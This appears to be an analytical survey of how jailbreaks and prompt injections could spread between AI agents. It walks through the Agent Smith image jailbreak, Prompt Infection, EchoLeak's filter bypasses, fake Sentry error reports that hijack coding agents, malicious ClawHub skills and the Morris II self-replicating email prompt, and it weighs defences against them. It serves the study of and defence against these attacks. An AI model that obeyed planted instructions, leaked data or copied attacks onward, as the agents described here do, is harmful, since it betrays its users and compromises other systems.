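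Jailbreaks spread as knowledge shared among attackers. This can do plenty of harm, because a beginner can copy an attack that took an expert hours to invent. AISI's ten-minute result shows the effect, since the expert in that test started from a flaw that others had already made public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes tests in which combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

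Publicity also helps defenders, because providers can read the same forums. According to The Indian Express, some people keep a new jailbreak secret so they can use it before companies close the loophole. A jailbreak that thousands of people are using is therefore likely to stop working sooner on a well-run service than one a single group keeps secret.

The industry's new severity ratings take account of this kind of spread. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft rating system for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the draft's four scores: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. An earlier proposal by Anthropic would give a high discoverability score to a technique already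 widely known online. None of the Forum's scores covers whether a jailbroken model's output could jailbreak another model, presumably because nobody has had reason to consider this with chat models.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it for all users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after outside testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and a related model for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive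 to suspend access to Fable 5* explains.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the company restored access on 1 July. Users did not have to install anything, whereas the owners of up to a million exposed computers each had to apply Microsoft's BlueKeep patch.

The fix also had a side effect for everyone at once, because the classifier now blocks harmless requests more often in routine programming work. It addresses only one technique. The company called that technique narrow and said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. It expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its plan for responding also depends on controlling the servers, since it keeps customers' data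 for 30 days to detect attacks and shut them down.

None of this is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one or filter its output. AISI notes that simple techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and that users can disable any separate filters. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

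The owner of an unpatched Windows computer wants to be safe and may eventually install the update. But the person who would have to install a fix for a downloaded model may be the same person who wants the forbidden answers. A business that runs an open model for its customers has better motives, but must still replace the old version itself.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. AISI sees early evidence that this works, though it is unclear how precisely. It also expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that good safeguards on the leading hosted models mostly delay misuse.

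### What a jailbreak would need in order to spread

A jailbreak could become contagious if three things changed.

The first is the audience. Another model would have to read the jailbroken model's output, as already happens among agents.

The output would also have to carry a working copy of the jailbreak, not just the forbidden answer. The tests by Anthropic and AISI measured how much forbidden detail the answers contained, not whether they carried the jailbreak. A long string of odd characters may not survive when a model summarises or rephrases it, while a jailbreak in plain language might have a better chance. If the next model is a different one, the jailbreak would also have to work on that model. Suppose that ten other models read each output, that the trigger arrives intact half the time, and that it works on 30 per cent of the models it reaches intact. The reproduction number is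 then 1.5. With five readers it is 0.75. If all the models are copies of one version and the trigger works on nearly all of them, the number is well above two even with five readers.

The third condition is memory. A model without lasting memory could pass on a jailbreak when it replies to a message, but the compromise would end with the session. An agent with lasting memory could keep exposing new readers to the jailbreak. Groups of agents that exchange messages and store them in lasting memory can meet all three conditions, and researchers have built infectious jailbreaks for such groups in simulation.

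## A simulated jailbreak that spreads between agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published the first formal model of a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, and tested it on up to about a million simulated agents. The agents chatted in pairs about pictures. One picture carried the jailbreak, which spread from one agent's memory to the next through ordinary conversation. The host is a single agent with its memory, and the weights of the underlying model never change.

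### How the picture travels

Most of the simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small, openly downloadable model from 2023 that reads both text and images. Each agent also had a record of its last three exchanges, an album of ten pictures, and a search component that finds the picture in the album closest to a piece of text. The agents' personalities came from a data set on the video game Animal Crossing, so an agent might be a snooty mouse or a lazy deer. Every round of chat had the same steps:

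1. The simulation divided the agents at random into questioners and answerers, and gave each questioner a partner.
2. The questioner wrote a short plan for choosing a picture, and its search component retrieved the best match from its album.
3. The questioner asked a question about the picture and sent the picture along with it.
4. The answerer replied and stored the picture in its own album. A full album dropped its oldest picture to make room.

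To exploit this, an attacker needs a picture that the search component will choose whatever the plan is, because otherwise the picture stays in the album. The model must also respond to the picture with a harmful sentence of the attacker's choice, both when asking and when answering. Gu and colleagues started from a harmless picture and used a program and 512 chat records from a practice run to find small changes that met both requirements. They confined the changes to a thin border, or spread them so faintly over the whole picture that people would not notice. Then they put the picture into one agent's album and let the simulation run.

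This meets all three conditions for a contagious jailbreak (an audience, a working copy and memory). The infected agent forwards the picture itself instead of having to reproduce the jailbreak in its own words, so later copies work as well as the first.

### The growth equation

Three probabilities describe the process:

- β is the chance that a carrier passes the picture on when it questions an agent that doesn't have it.
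- γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round.
- α is the chance that a carrier actually produces the harmful sentence.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, and N the number of agents. A round consists of N/2 chats. A chat creates a new carrier if the questioner has the picture (probability c), the answerer does not (probability 1 − c) and the transfer succeeds (probability β). A round therefore produces N/2 × βc(1 − c) new carriers on average, which raises the share c by βc(1 − c)/2. In the same round the share falls by γc, as some carriers lose the picture. In a large population luck averages out, and treating the rounds as continuous time t gives

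dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The equation divides by two because only answerers can catch the picture, and only half of the agents answer in any round. It does not contain α because a carrier can pass the picture on without misbehaving. The share of agents that visibly misbehave is αc.

The right-hand side factors into c × (β/2 − γ − βc/2). If β is at most 2γ, the bracket is negative for every c above zero, so the share of carriers shrinks towards zero from any starting value. If β is greater than 2γ, a few carriers multiply at first. Growth then slows as more chats reach agents that already have the picture, and it stops when the bracket equals zero, at c = 1 − 2γ/β.

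If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the share of carriers settles at 75 per cent, although individual agents keep losing the picture and catching it again. With α at 0.95, about 71 per cent of the agents misbehave in each round. Raising γ to 0.4 would end the outbreak.

The reproduction number gives the same threshold. While carriers are rare, each one passes the picture on β/2 times a round and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ), which is four in the example. It is above one exactly when β is greater than 2γ.

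### One carrier among a million

Suppose every transfer succeeds and no agent ever loses the picture, so β is 1 and γ is 0. One of a million agents carries the picture at the start. Under the equation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of about 1.65 (the square root of e) each round. For 90 per cent of agents to carry the picture, this ratio has to rise from 1:999,999 to 9:1, or about nine-million-fold. The natural logarithm of nine million is about 16, and each round adds one half to the logarithm of the ratio, so this takes about 32 rounds. An attacker who compromised the agents directly would have to reach about 28,000 per round to match this.

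The continuous equation slightly overstates how fast the jailbreak spreads. In the simulation, a carrier can infect at most one other agent a round, and only when it is a questioner, so the early growth factor is 1.5. Calculated round by round, the same model has infected only about a third of the agents after 32 rounds and needs 38 to reach 90 per cent. To match that, the direct attacker would have to reach about 24,000 agents a round.

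Contagion's advantage over direct attack grows with the population. By the equation, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, but to keep pace, the direct attacker would have to go from attacking 28,000 agents a round to attacking almost 20 million.

How hard it is to compromise 28,000 agents a round depends on how long a round lasts. If the agents chat once a minute, the direct attacker must compromise almost 500 every second. If they chat once a day, the attacker needs to compromise only one every three seconds, which an ordinary script could do if the attacker can reach the agents at all.

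### What happened in the simulations

In the main experiments, Gu and colleagues used 256 agents and a single carrier. After 15 to 17 rounds, 90 per cent of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once. This is close to the 15.5 rounds the equation predicts if every transfer succeeds and nothing is lost.

They compared this with a sequential attack, which compromises one agent per round with a jailbreak that does not spread. It reached about one eighth of the agents in 32 rounds. This follows from the attack's fixed rate, since one agent per round for 32 rounds is 32 of the 256 agents. An attacker who could compromise 15 agents per round would have kept pace with the picture's spread.

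Gu and colleagues also tried two prompt injections. One was a picture with written instructions on it, including an order to select that picture. The other was a planted record in an agent's chat history. Neither infected any agents. Because both failed on the first agent, these results are little evidence of whether written instructions can spread once they work.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that injected text can spread between agents. They put groups of 10 to 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o into random pairs and compromised one agent at the start. The text reached every agent after about 5 turns in the smallest group and about 11 in the largest, following the S-shaped curve that the growth equation produces. Each agent drew on only three memories at a time, which the software chose partly by an importance score that the model itself assigned. The text was written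 to raise its own score, and without that manipulation the outbreak soon died out. Like the picture, the text thus depended on being retrieved ahead of the other items an agent had stored.

#### Small memories

An agent with a smaller album loses the picture sooner, which raises γ. With albums of two pictures, between 44 and 56 per cent of the agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16, compared with 78 to 90 per cent with albums of ten. But even with albums of two, the share passed 90 per cent in about round 23. Keeping a longer record of past conversations made little difference.

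A rough calculation shows why such a short memory didn't stop the spread. A picture drops out of an album of two once its owner has answered twice. Agents question as often as they answer, so a carrier on average also questions twice in that time, and can pass the picture on each time. The reproduction number is therefore about two, or about ten with an album of ten.

With a reproduction number of two, the equation predicts a final share of carriers of 50 per cent, well below what the simulation reached, probably because it treats γ as constant. In the simulation, carriers kept receiving fresh copies of the picture from one another, so they lost it less often as the outbreak grew. An operator who used the equation to choose a memory size would underestimate the outbreak.

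#### Two models, and carriers without symptoms

In another experiment, half of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, a different open model. Almost all agents of both kinds became infected. Gu and colleagues had designed the picture to work on both models, which weakens the result as evidence against using different models as a protection. They did not test whether a picture made for one model would infect agents running on the other.

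Some attacks failed when the altered border was only four pixels wide. In three failures the researchers examined, the picture still spread readily (β stayed high), but the carriers stopped producing the exact harmful sentence (α fell). Often they produced something close to it, such as the sentence with an irrelevant remark added, which the strict scoring did not count. A monitor that checks only for harmful output would miss many carriers in such a population.

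#### The run with a million agents

The abstract and opening figure of *Agent Smith* describe a single infected agent among a million. To save computing time, the researchers began the actual run with the picture in the albums of 1,024 of the 1,048,576 agents, or one in every 1,024. By round 22, 96 per cent of the agents were producing the harmful sentence.

The claim that one picture in one album can infect a million agents is an extrapolation. According to the equation, a single carrier would have needed about 14 more rounds, and even the shortened simulation took nearly a month on eight high-end processors. The longer run would probably have succeeded, since outbreaks from one carrier took hold in populations of 256 and 1,024. With an album of ten, the first carrier loses the picture before passing it on only if it has to answer ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand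 attempts.

### Defences that spread and defences that delete

The threshold gives defenders a target of β at or below 2γ. Gu and colleagues left open how to reach it in practice.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, proposed the first dedicated defence, which counters the malicious picture with another contagious picture. The defender controls only a few agents. When one of them receives a picture that leads to a suspicious reply, it makes a "cure", a harmless picture that the search component ranks slightly above the malicious one. The cure then spreads through ordinary chats and displaces the malicious picture. The model that judged the replies was wrong about one time in nine, but this made little difference because the defending agents met the malicious picture repeatedly.

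With four defending agents out of 128, the share of infected agents peaked at 55 to 78 per cent and fell to between 0 and 3 per cent by round 50. Without the defence, it was still above 93 per cent then. But the defence starts late, because a defending agent must first encounter the malicious picture. By round 32, between 84 and 92 per cent of the agents had been infected at least once, so a defence like this comes too late for most of them if a single harmful action does the damage.

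An attacker can respond by altering a cure picture until the search component ranks it even higher. Wu and colleagues tested this by releasing such a picture in round 65, and the second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. The researchers argue that defenders have the easier task, because a cure only has to rank highest in the search, while an attack picture must also make the model misbehave.

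Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that the cure leaves agents retrieving the same few pictures. In their tests, the variety of pictures agents retrieved under Cowpox averaged 69 to 78 per cent of normal. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned of monotonous conversations.

Ma and colleagues instead propose that each agent inspect its own album. Before chatting with others, the agent holds short imaginary conversations with itself in several roles. A healthy agent picks different pictures for different roles, while an infected one keeps picking the same picture and giving similar replies. If the infection looks recent, the agent deletes its newest picture. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and repeats this on any half that looks infected until it has narrowed the problem down to three pictures or fewer, which it deletes.

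In simulations that started with four of 128 agents infected, this defence kept the share of agents ever infected at or below 5.47 per cent, and at zero in most runs. In the equation, it raises γ enough to stop the outbreak from starting. It also roughly doubles the computing time, raises false alarms for 6 to 7 per cent of healthy agents, and loses some memories. In a test, the deletion step removed 97.7 per cent of the malicious pictures but also about a fifth of the harmless ones.

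The choice between the two defences depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs all of them can have each one check its own album. When the agents belong to many people, the check directly benefits only the agents that run it, while Cowpox can help agents that its operator does not control.

Self-inspection may also be easier to evade than these results suggest. It looks for agents that retrieve one picture almost every time. An attacker could design a picture that agents would retrieve only half the time, which would make an infected agent look more normal. With albums of ten pictures, it would still have a reproduction number of about five.

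For text, Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling every message from another agent so that the receiving model can tell it apart from its user's instructions. Neither the label nor the existing defences they tried stopped the spread on their own, but combinations of the two worked well.

### What carries over to deployed agents

#### Random mixing

In the simulations, any agent could meet any other, and each met one partner per round. Deployed agents have much more uneven contacts, which can make an outbreak easier or harder.

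On a forum where every agent reads every post, one message reaches the whole population. Even the most resistant model analysed in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* passes the outbreak threshold there once the population exceeds ten agents. Making a model ten times harder to compromise does not reduce the spread if each message also reaches ten times as many agents.

Personal assistants linked only by their users' files have far fewer contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates workflows in which an assistant receives an average of between 1.2 files (in the lightest) and 4.6 files (in the busiest) from other assistants over the whole run. In the lightest workflows, if a fifth of those transfers failed to pass on the attack, the reproduction number for an assistant with average contacts would be just below one. The attack can still spread without random meetings. In larger simulations with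 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, along chains of up to eight hops.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the reproduction number into its factors and matches each to a defence. For example, isolating agents reduces contact, and detecting a compromise early shortens how long it stays active. In *Agent Smith*, nobody detects or cleans up infections, and a carrier recovers only when newer pictures push out the malicious one.

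The same analysis warns that real groups of agents violate the assumptions behind such formulas because they share servers and login credentials, change their connections over time, and have defenders who react. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the reproduction number has to be estimated for each deployment, and that a test of a single attack step is not enough to determine it. For instance, the projection for OpenClaw personal agents in *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes the number of contacts.

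#### Small models from 2023

LLaVA-1.5 could resist some harmful prompts. When Gu and colleagues gave it 574 harmful strings from a standard test set, it responded unsafely to only 28, and they chose their targets from the rest. But it is a far weaker model than those behind today's products.

Ma and colleagues repeated the attack on three other small models, InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, and report that without a defence it eventually infected every agent. The published figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places in every column, which suggests a copying error, so at least one of the two results is doubtful. All of these models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model behind a provider's filters.

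Using a more capable model does not necessarily make an attack less likely to spread. When Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a chain, GPT-3.5 stopped more attacks than the stronger GPT-4o, but often by accident, because it garbled the instructions or failed to act on them. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring attacks, but when an attack succeeded, it copied the instructions more accurately for the next agent.

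#### Stored and forwarded pictures

The attack needs agents that store pictures, search them, and send them on intact. Gu and colleagues also tested it with software that randomly resized, flipped or compressed the pictures. When the attack used stronger alterations designed to survive this, the infection rate still reached about 90 per cent, though it fluctuated from round to round. An agent that stored only a written description of each picture should stop the spread, because the description would not contain the altered pixels. Lee and Tiwari's experiment is more relevant to the many agents that keep their memories as text.

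#### An attacker with the same models

Gu and colleagues had the full weights of both the model and the search component, and calculated the changes to the picture directly from them. An attacker can do this with any open model. The weights of a leading commercial model are normally secret, so the attacker would have to design the picture on other models and hope it also works on the commercial one, as Zou and colleagues did with their strings of text.

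However, keeping the model secret protects less against the spread than against the harmful output. The spread depends mainly on the component that searches the agents' memories, and *Agent Smith* used CLIP, which anyone can download. A company could build agents on a secret model and still use a public search component like this one. An attacker could then design a picture that these agents reliably retrieve and forward, without knowing anything about the model. The picture might produce no harmful output at first, but it would already be in many of the agents' albums if the company later switched to a model that responds to it.

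## Prompt injection planted in one source that many agents read

The agents in *Agent Smith* infected one another. In most prompt injections against real products, an attacker instead plants instructions in one source, such as a web page or an error log, and every agent that reads the source gets the instructions directly from it. Security researchers often call such an attack a chain, but the word has two meanings.

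An attack chain can mean a series of steps inside one victim, as when an assistant reads hidden instructions, obeys them, opens a file with one of its tools and sends the contents out. It can also mean a series of victims, each of which compromises the next. Only the second kind is contagion, since an attack with many steps may still compromise only one agent.

### Long chains that stay in one place

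Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, put both meanings into one list. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a way of running malware, which they call promptware, and they divide its course into seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: the attacker's instructions get into the text that the model reads.
2. *Privilege escalation*: a jailbreak makes the model do what its training or its operator forbids.
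3. *Reconnaissance*: the instructions have the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. *Persistence*: the instructions survive the session, in a stored document or in the assistant's own memory.
5. *Command and control*: the compromised assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack reaches further agents, users, applications or systems.
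7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker gets what the attack was for, such as stolen data or money.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. The paper covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and none has more than five stages.

Contagion would appear in the lateral movement stage of an attack. Brodt and colleagues find lateral movement in none of the three incidents from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then. Their definition is broad enough to include an attack that moves from an assistant to another program on the same device, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a drift towards contagion.

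The paper's table gives four of the 11 incidents a label that appears to mean abuse of permissions within one device or system. In one of these, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and spy on the user through Zoom. Of another three, one went through a software supply chain, one through a pipeline of connected tools, and one from one application to another. The table does not record any of these three as copying itself. Only the remaining four passed instructions on in a way that could continue from victim to victim. One of these is Lee and Tiwari's experiment with text that spreads between agents.

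The number of stages in an attack is a poor indicator of whether it spreads. The paper's summary table shows 22 attacks with four or more stages (the abstract gives at least 21, the introduction at least 15). Half of those 22 involved no lateral movement, even in the broad sense.

Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, so a large number of victims does not show contagion either.

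### EchoLeak: one email, no click

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The attack began with an email containing hidden instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, so the researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to the employee who received it. They also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents it needed for the answer.

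The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into a web address and include that address in its answer. A filter normally removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. Somebody still has to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which the employee's software fetches automatically. Microsoft had also blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed the details to their server.

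This is a long chain in the first sense, with a separate trick for each safeguard, and it ends with the theft of one employee's data. Copilot's answer appeared on the employee's screen, while the attacker received the secret. Copilot could not send email on its own, so it had no direct way to pass the instructions to a colleague's Copilot. To reach a thousand victims, an attacker would have had to email a thousand people.

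The attack needed no click, but it worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that brought up the email. Such requests are routine, and the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

EchoLeak was a demonstration that worked on a product in commercial use, which is what Reddy and Gujral mean by calling it a "real-world" exploit. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published anything, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The claim that EchoLeak was the first injection to extract data from a production system is doubtful, because Brodt and colleagues list demonstrations against Bing Chat in 2023 and Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. EchoLeak's novelty seems to be that it didn't require the user to click anything.

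### Fake error reports for coding agents

The Sentry service collects error reports from running software so that developers can see what went wrong. Each project has a key for sending reports, which developers put in their websites' public code because visitors' browsers need it. Anyone who copies the key can add reports to the project.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that read those reports. The attacker sends a false error containing a section labelled as the solution and formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report, treats the attacker's command as guidance and runs it with all the developer's privileges. The attacker can then reach passwords, cloud keys and private code.

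Tenet, which specialises in the security of AI agents, found 2,388 organisations whose keys would have accepted such a report. In its tests, more than 100 agents acted on planted errors. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, they belonged to more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85 per cent across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but not the number of attempts.

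An outsider can write to the error log at 2,388 organisations. For the attack to work, an organisation must also have an agent connected to that log and a developer who asks the agent to deal with errors. As far as these accounts show, nobody has published how many of the 2,388 meet both conditions, so multiplying 2,388 by 0.85 to get about 2,000 is not a sound estimate of how many organisations an attacker could take over.

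Tenet's test went further than Aim's because agents at real organisations ran the planted command. But the command fetched a test package that Tenet controlled, so this too was a demonstration. CPO Magazine reported in June 2026 that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

Each report goes into one project's log, so an attacker needs many reports to reach many organisations, but a script can send them all. Within an organisation, one report can reach every agent that reads the log. CPO Magazine goes further than the other accounts here and says that a single injection took over all the coding agents at the $250 billion company.

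Nobody has repaired the underlying weakness. Tenet told Sentry about it on 3 June. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string of text, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This counts against one remedy Reddy and Gujral propose for EchoLeak, which is to tag outside content and tell the model never to obey it. Tags may reduce successful attacks, but they rely on the same model to respect them.

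### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace for *skills*, add-ons that give the assistant new abilities. SC Media reports that in early 2026 Oren Yomtov of Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on offer, with some help from his own OpenClaw assistant. He found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these listed a fake prerequisite that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers.

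This attack put working malware where real users would install it. The number of victims is unknown. Many malicious skills stayed online after the first removals and had thousands of downloads, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, but a download doesn't prove that the malware ran.

Fake prerequisites are older than AI and can fool a person as well as an agent, so some infections may not have involved prompt injection. But the agent makes the consequences worse. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, stored credentials and logged-in accounts without a conventional exploit.

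ClawHub resembles npm, where Shai-Hulud's packages came from its victims' own accounts. On ClawHub, however, the attackers seem to have uploaded the malicious skills themselves. VPNCentral reports that researchers traced 1,184 malicious skills to only 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers had signed up as developers in late January. If infected users had been publishing the skills, malicious versions should have appeared under many unconnected names, including publishers with a clean history.

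The count rose from Koi's 341 skills to 1,184 within days, probably because researchers searched further or counted differently, not because of an outbreak. Attackers may also have uploaded more skills in the meantime. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* notes that OpenClaw was also growing very quickly at the time. Fast user growth alone would make infections accelerate, even if no victim passed on anything.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of harm, because it doesn't account for how many people install each one.

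### Broadcasting to readers

A prompt injection planted in a widely read source can reach many agents without the attacker having to send it to each one, because every agent that reads the source can read the injection too. Suppose 2,000 agents a day read a poisoned web page for the first time and 5 per cent of them obey it. Then 100 more agents a day obey the injection, or 1,000 in ten days, though the attacker planted it only once.

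The compromised agents publish nothing, so the page remains the only source. If somebody removes the page after one day, the total stays at 100. Suppose instead that each compromised agent also compromises one more agent every day. The 100 agents from the first day then become 200 on the second, and more than 50,000 by the tenth, although the page has been gone for nine days.

The number of agents that read a source therefore determines the exposure, and it varies greatly among the three cases. The EchoLeak email had one reader for each mailbox it went to. A false error report reaches every agent working on that project. A skill on ClawHub can reach every OpenClaw user if it becomes popular. It makes sense for an operator to check the sources with the most readers first.

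Removing the planted item prevents new exposure, but it does not always cure the agents that have already read it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the first, the instructions exist only in an outside document or email, and the agent obeys them whenever it retrieves that item, so deleting the item also cures the agent. In the second, the instructions are stored in the agent's own long-term memory and affect every later conversation, so somebody has to clean each agent's memory separately.

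In an October 2024 demonstration, the planted memory contained instructions for ChatGPT to keep fetching new orders from pages on GitHub. An attacker could direct thousands of assistants by editing one such page. But GitHub could cut them all off from new orders by deleting the pages, although the planted memory would remain in each assistant.

If a false error report has already exposed a developer's cloud key, deleting the report does not make the key secret again. The attacker can also plant the item again in any source where anyone can write. Sentry's keys are public by design, and VPNCentral reports that ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish skills. Removing items one at a time from sources like these may never keep up with the attacker.

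### Write access

Each of these attacks would become contagious if the compromised agents wrote the attacker's instructions somewhere that other agents read.

Copilot had no such access by itself. An assistant of this kind could pass on a self-replicating prompt if it could send email or edit documents that colleagues' assistants retrieve. A convenience feature, such as sending routine replies automatically, could give it that ability.

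To spread itself through ClawHub, malware would need the right to publish there. ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was old enough, and an infected assistant may hold its owner's GitHub login. The malware could use that login to upload a new malicious skill or alter one the owner had already published. Reports of the ClawHub campaign don't mention this, but a worm could spread this way.

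The coding agents in Tenet's test already had the access needed to write to other projects' error logs. Anyone with a project's public key can write to its log, and a hijacked agent that can run commands on the internet can do so just as the attacker can. Tenet's package did not plant errors in other projects because it contained no command to do so.

To bring the reproduction number to one, each hijacked agent would have to plant errors at roughly 24 new organisations, which a program could do in seconds. This estimate assumes that Tenet planted errors at all 2,388 organisations, that agents at 100 of them (about one in 24) obeyed, and that the same rate holds elsewhere. If Tenet tried fewer organisations, the true success rate is higher and each agent would need to reach fewer than 24.

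But, as with MOVEit, the attacker would gain little from contagion, because a script can directly reach any organisation that an outbreak through public keys could reach. Contagion would help with sources that outsiders can't write to, such as a company's internal task list. An agent hijacked through a public error log could add an item to that list, where agents with no connection to Sentry would read it.

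Tenet's later demonstration came a little closer to an outbreak. Tenet planted instructions in logs and alerts on Sentry and two other widely used services, Cloudflare and Datadog. SecurityWeek reports that in one part of the demonstration, Tenet turned one AI into an insider that vouched for the attacker to the next. The output of one compromised agent therefore helped to compromise another, which did not happen in any of the three main cases. In an outbreak, the second agent would have to do the same to a third, and SecurityWeek does not report that happening.

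Some defences work against only one of the two patterns. Brodt and colleagues discuss software that compares what an assistant reads with what it writes to catch instructions that copy themselves. This could stop a self-replicating prompt, but it would have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot's answer contained a secret and an image link but no copy of the email's instructions. Restricting what the agent may do after reading outside text is more useful against a broadcast. In one method, the agent plans all its actions from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, so planted text can't add new ones. This suits an assistant that summarises email, but it suits a coding agent less well because the developer wants that agent to decide what to do based on the error report.

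Limiting write access is simpler, and it works against contagion even when the injection succeeds. An agent that reads public error reports could be allowed to propose changes but not publish them, so that a person reviews the changes before another agent reads them. The reviewer may still miss a malicious change. Brodt and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits in which a planted message led GitHub's coding assistant to insert a backdoor that could pass human review.

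## Prompts that copy themselves through email and documents

EchoLeak did not spread, because Copilot had no direct way to pass the instructions on to other assistants. In a laboratory in 2024, researchers built an attack that does spread through email. In 2026, a data scientist demonstrated one that spreads through Microsoft Word documents.

### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an email attack called Morris-II, named after the program that spread across the internet in 1988. The attack targets email assistants that store the messages they receive. When the owner asks for a reply or a new email, the assistant searches the stored messages for similar ones and gives them to a language model as background.

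The attacker sends one email containing a self-replicating prompt, and the assistant stores it with the rest of the mail. When the owner later asks for a draft reply, the search retrieves that email and the model follows the prompt. It writes an ordinary reply but adds private details from other stored messages and a copy of the prompt. Once the owner sends the reply, the recipient's assistant stores it too, so the host in this contagion is an assistant together with its stored mail.

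The private details go to the person the owner was writing to, not to the attacker, because the model writes the text of an email but doesn't choose its recipient. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people, or as sending spam if the instructions ask for that instead. The details were also unreliable. In a test that collected only email addresses, 26 per cent of the addresses the model listed did not appear in the ten emails it had read.

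#### How often the instructions got through

Cohen and colleagues built their own assistant and ran it mainly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They tested it on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails are public. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and the poisoned one. They counted a copy as successful only if the assistant reproduced the instructions word for word. The figures are therefore a lower bound, because a slightly altered copy might still work.

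When the model read 20 emails as background, about one in five of its replies contained both the copied instructions and private information. The rate was similar when the model expanded a draft and lower when it wrote an email from only a subject line.

One in five is close to what chance would give, since the assistant picked 20 emails out of about 100. A real mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, so the assistant would have far more emails to choose from besides the poisoned one. The poisoned email's wording helps only somewhat. When the search returned 70 per cent of the mailbox, it included a poisoned email that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1 per cent of the time, and one that opened with general greetings 19.5 per cent of the time.

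Repeated copying was much less of an obstacle. The researchers put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the email down each line, assuming that the search always found it. Up to the 11th hop, more than 90 per cent of attempts produced an exact copy along with private information. Over the remaining hops, the rate fell to between 40 and 80 per cent, depending on how many emails the model read.

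They repeated the test on four models with ten emails as background: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen to 64 per cent by the 20th hop. If the risk was the same at every hop, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about 2 per cent of copies each time. All four models are now old, and a newer one might refuse the instructions more often or copy them more faithfully.

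A test along a single line, where each assistant can pass the prompt to only one other, cannot show a reproduction number above one. If one attempt in five succeeds, an infected assistant would have to write to five uninfected people with the same kind of assistant to reach a reproduction number of one. If only one recipient in ten has such an assistant, it would have to write to 50 people. It may have months to do so, because the poisoned email stays in the store until somebody deletes it.

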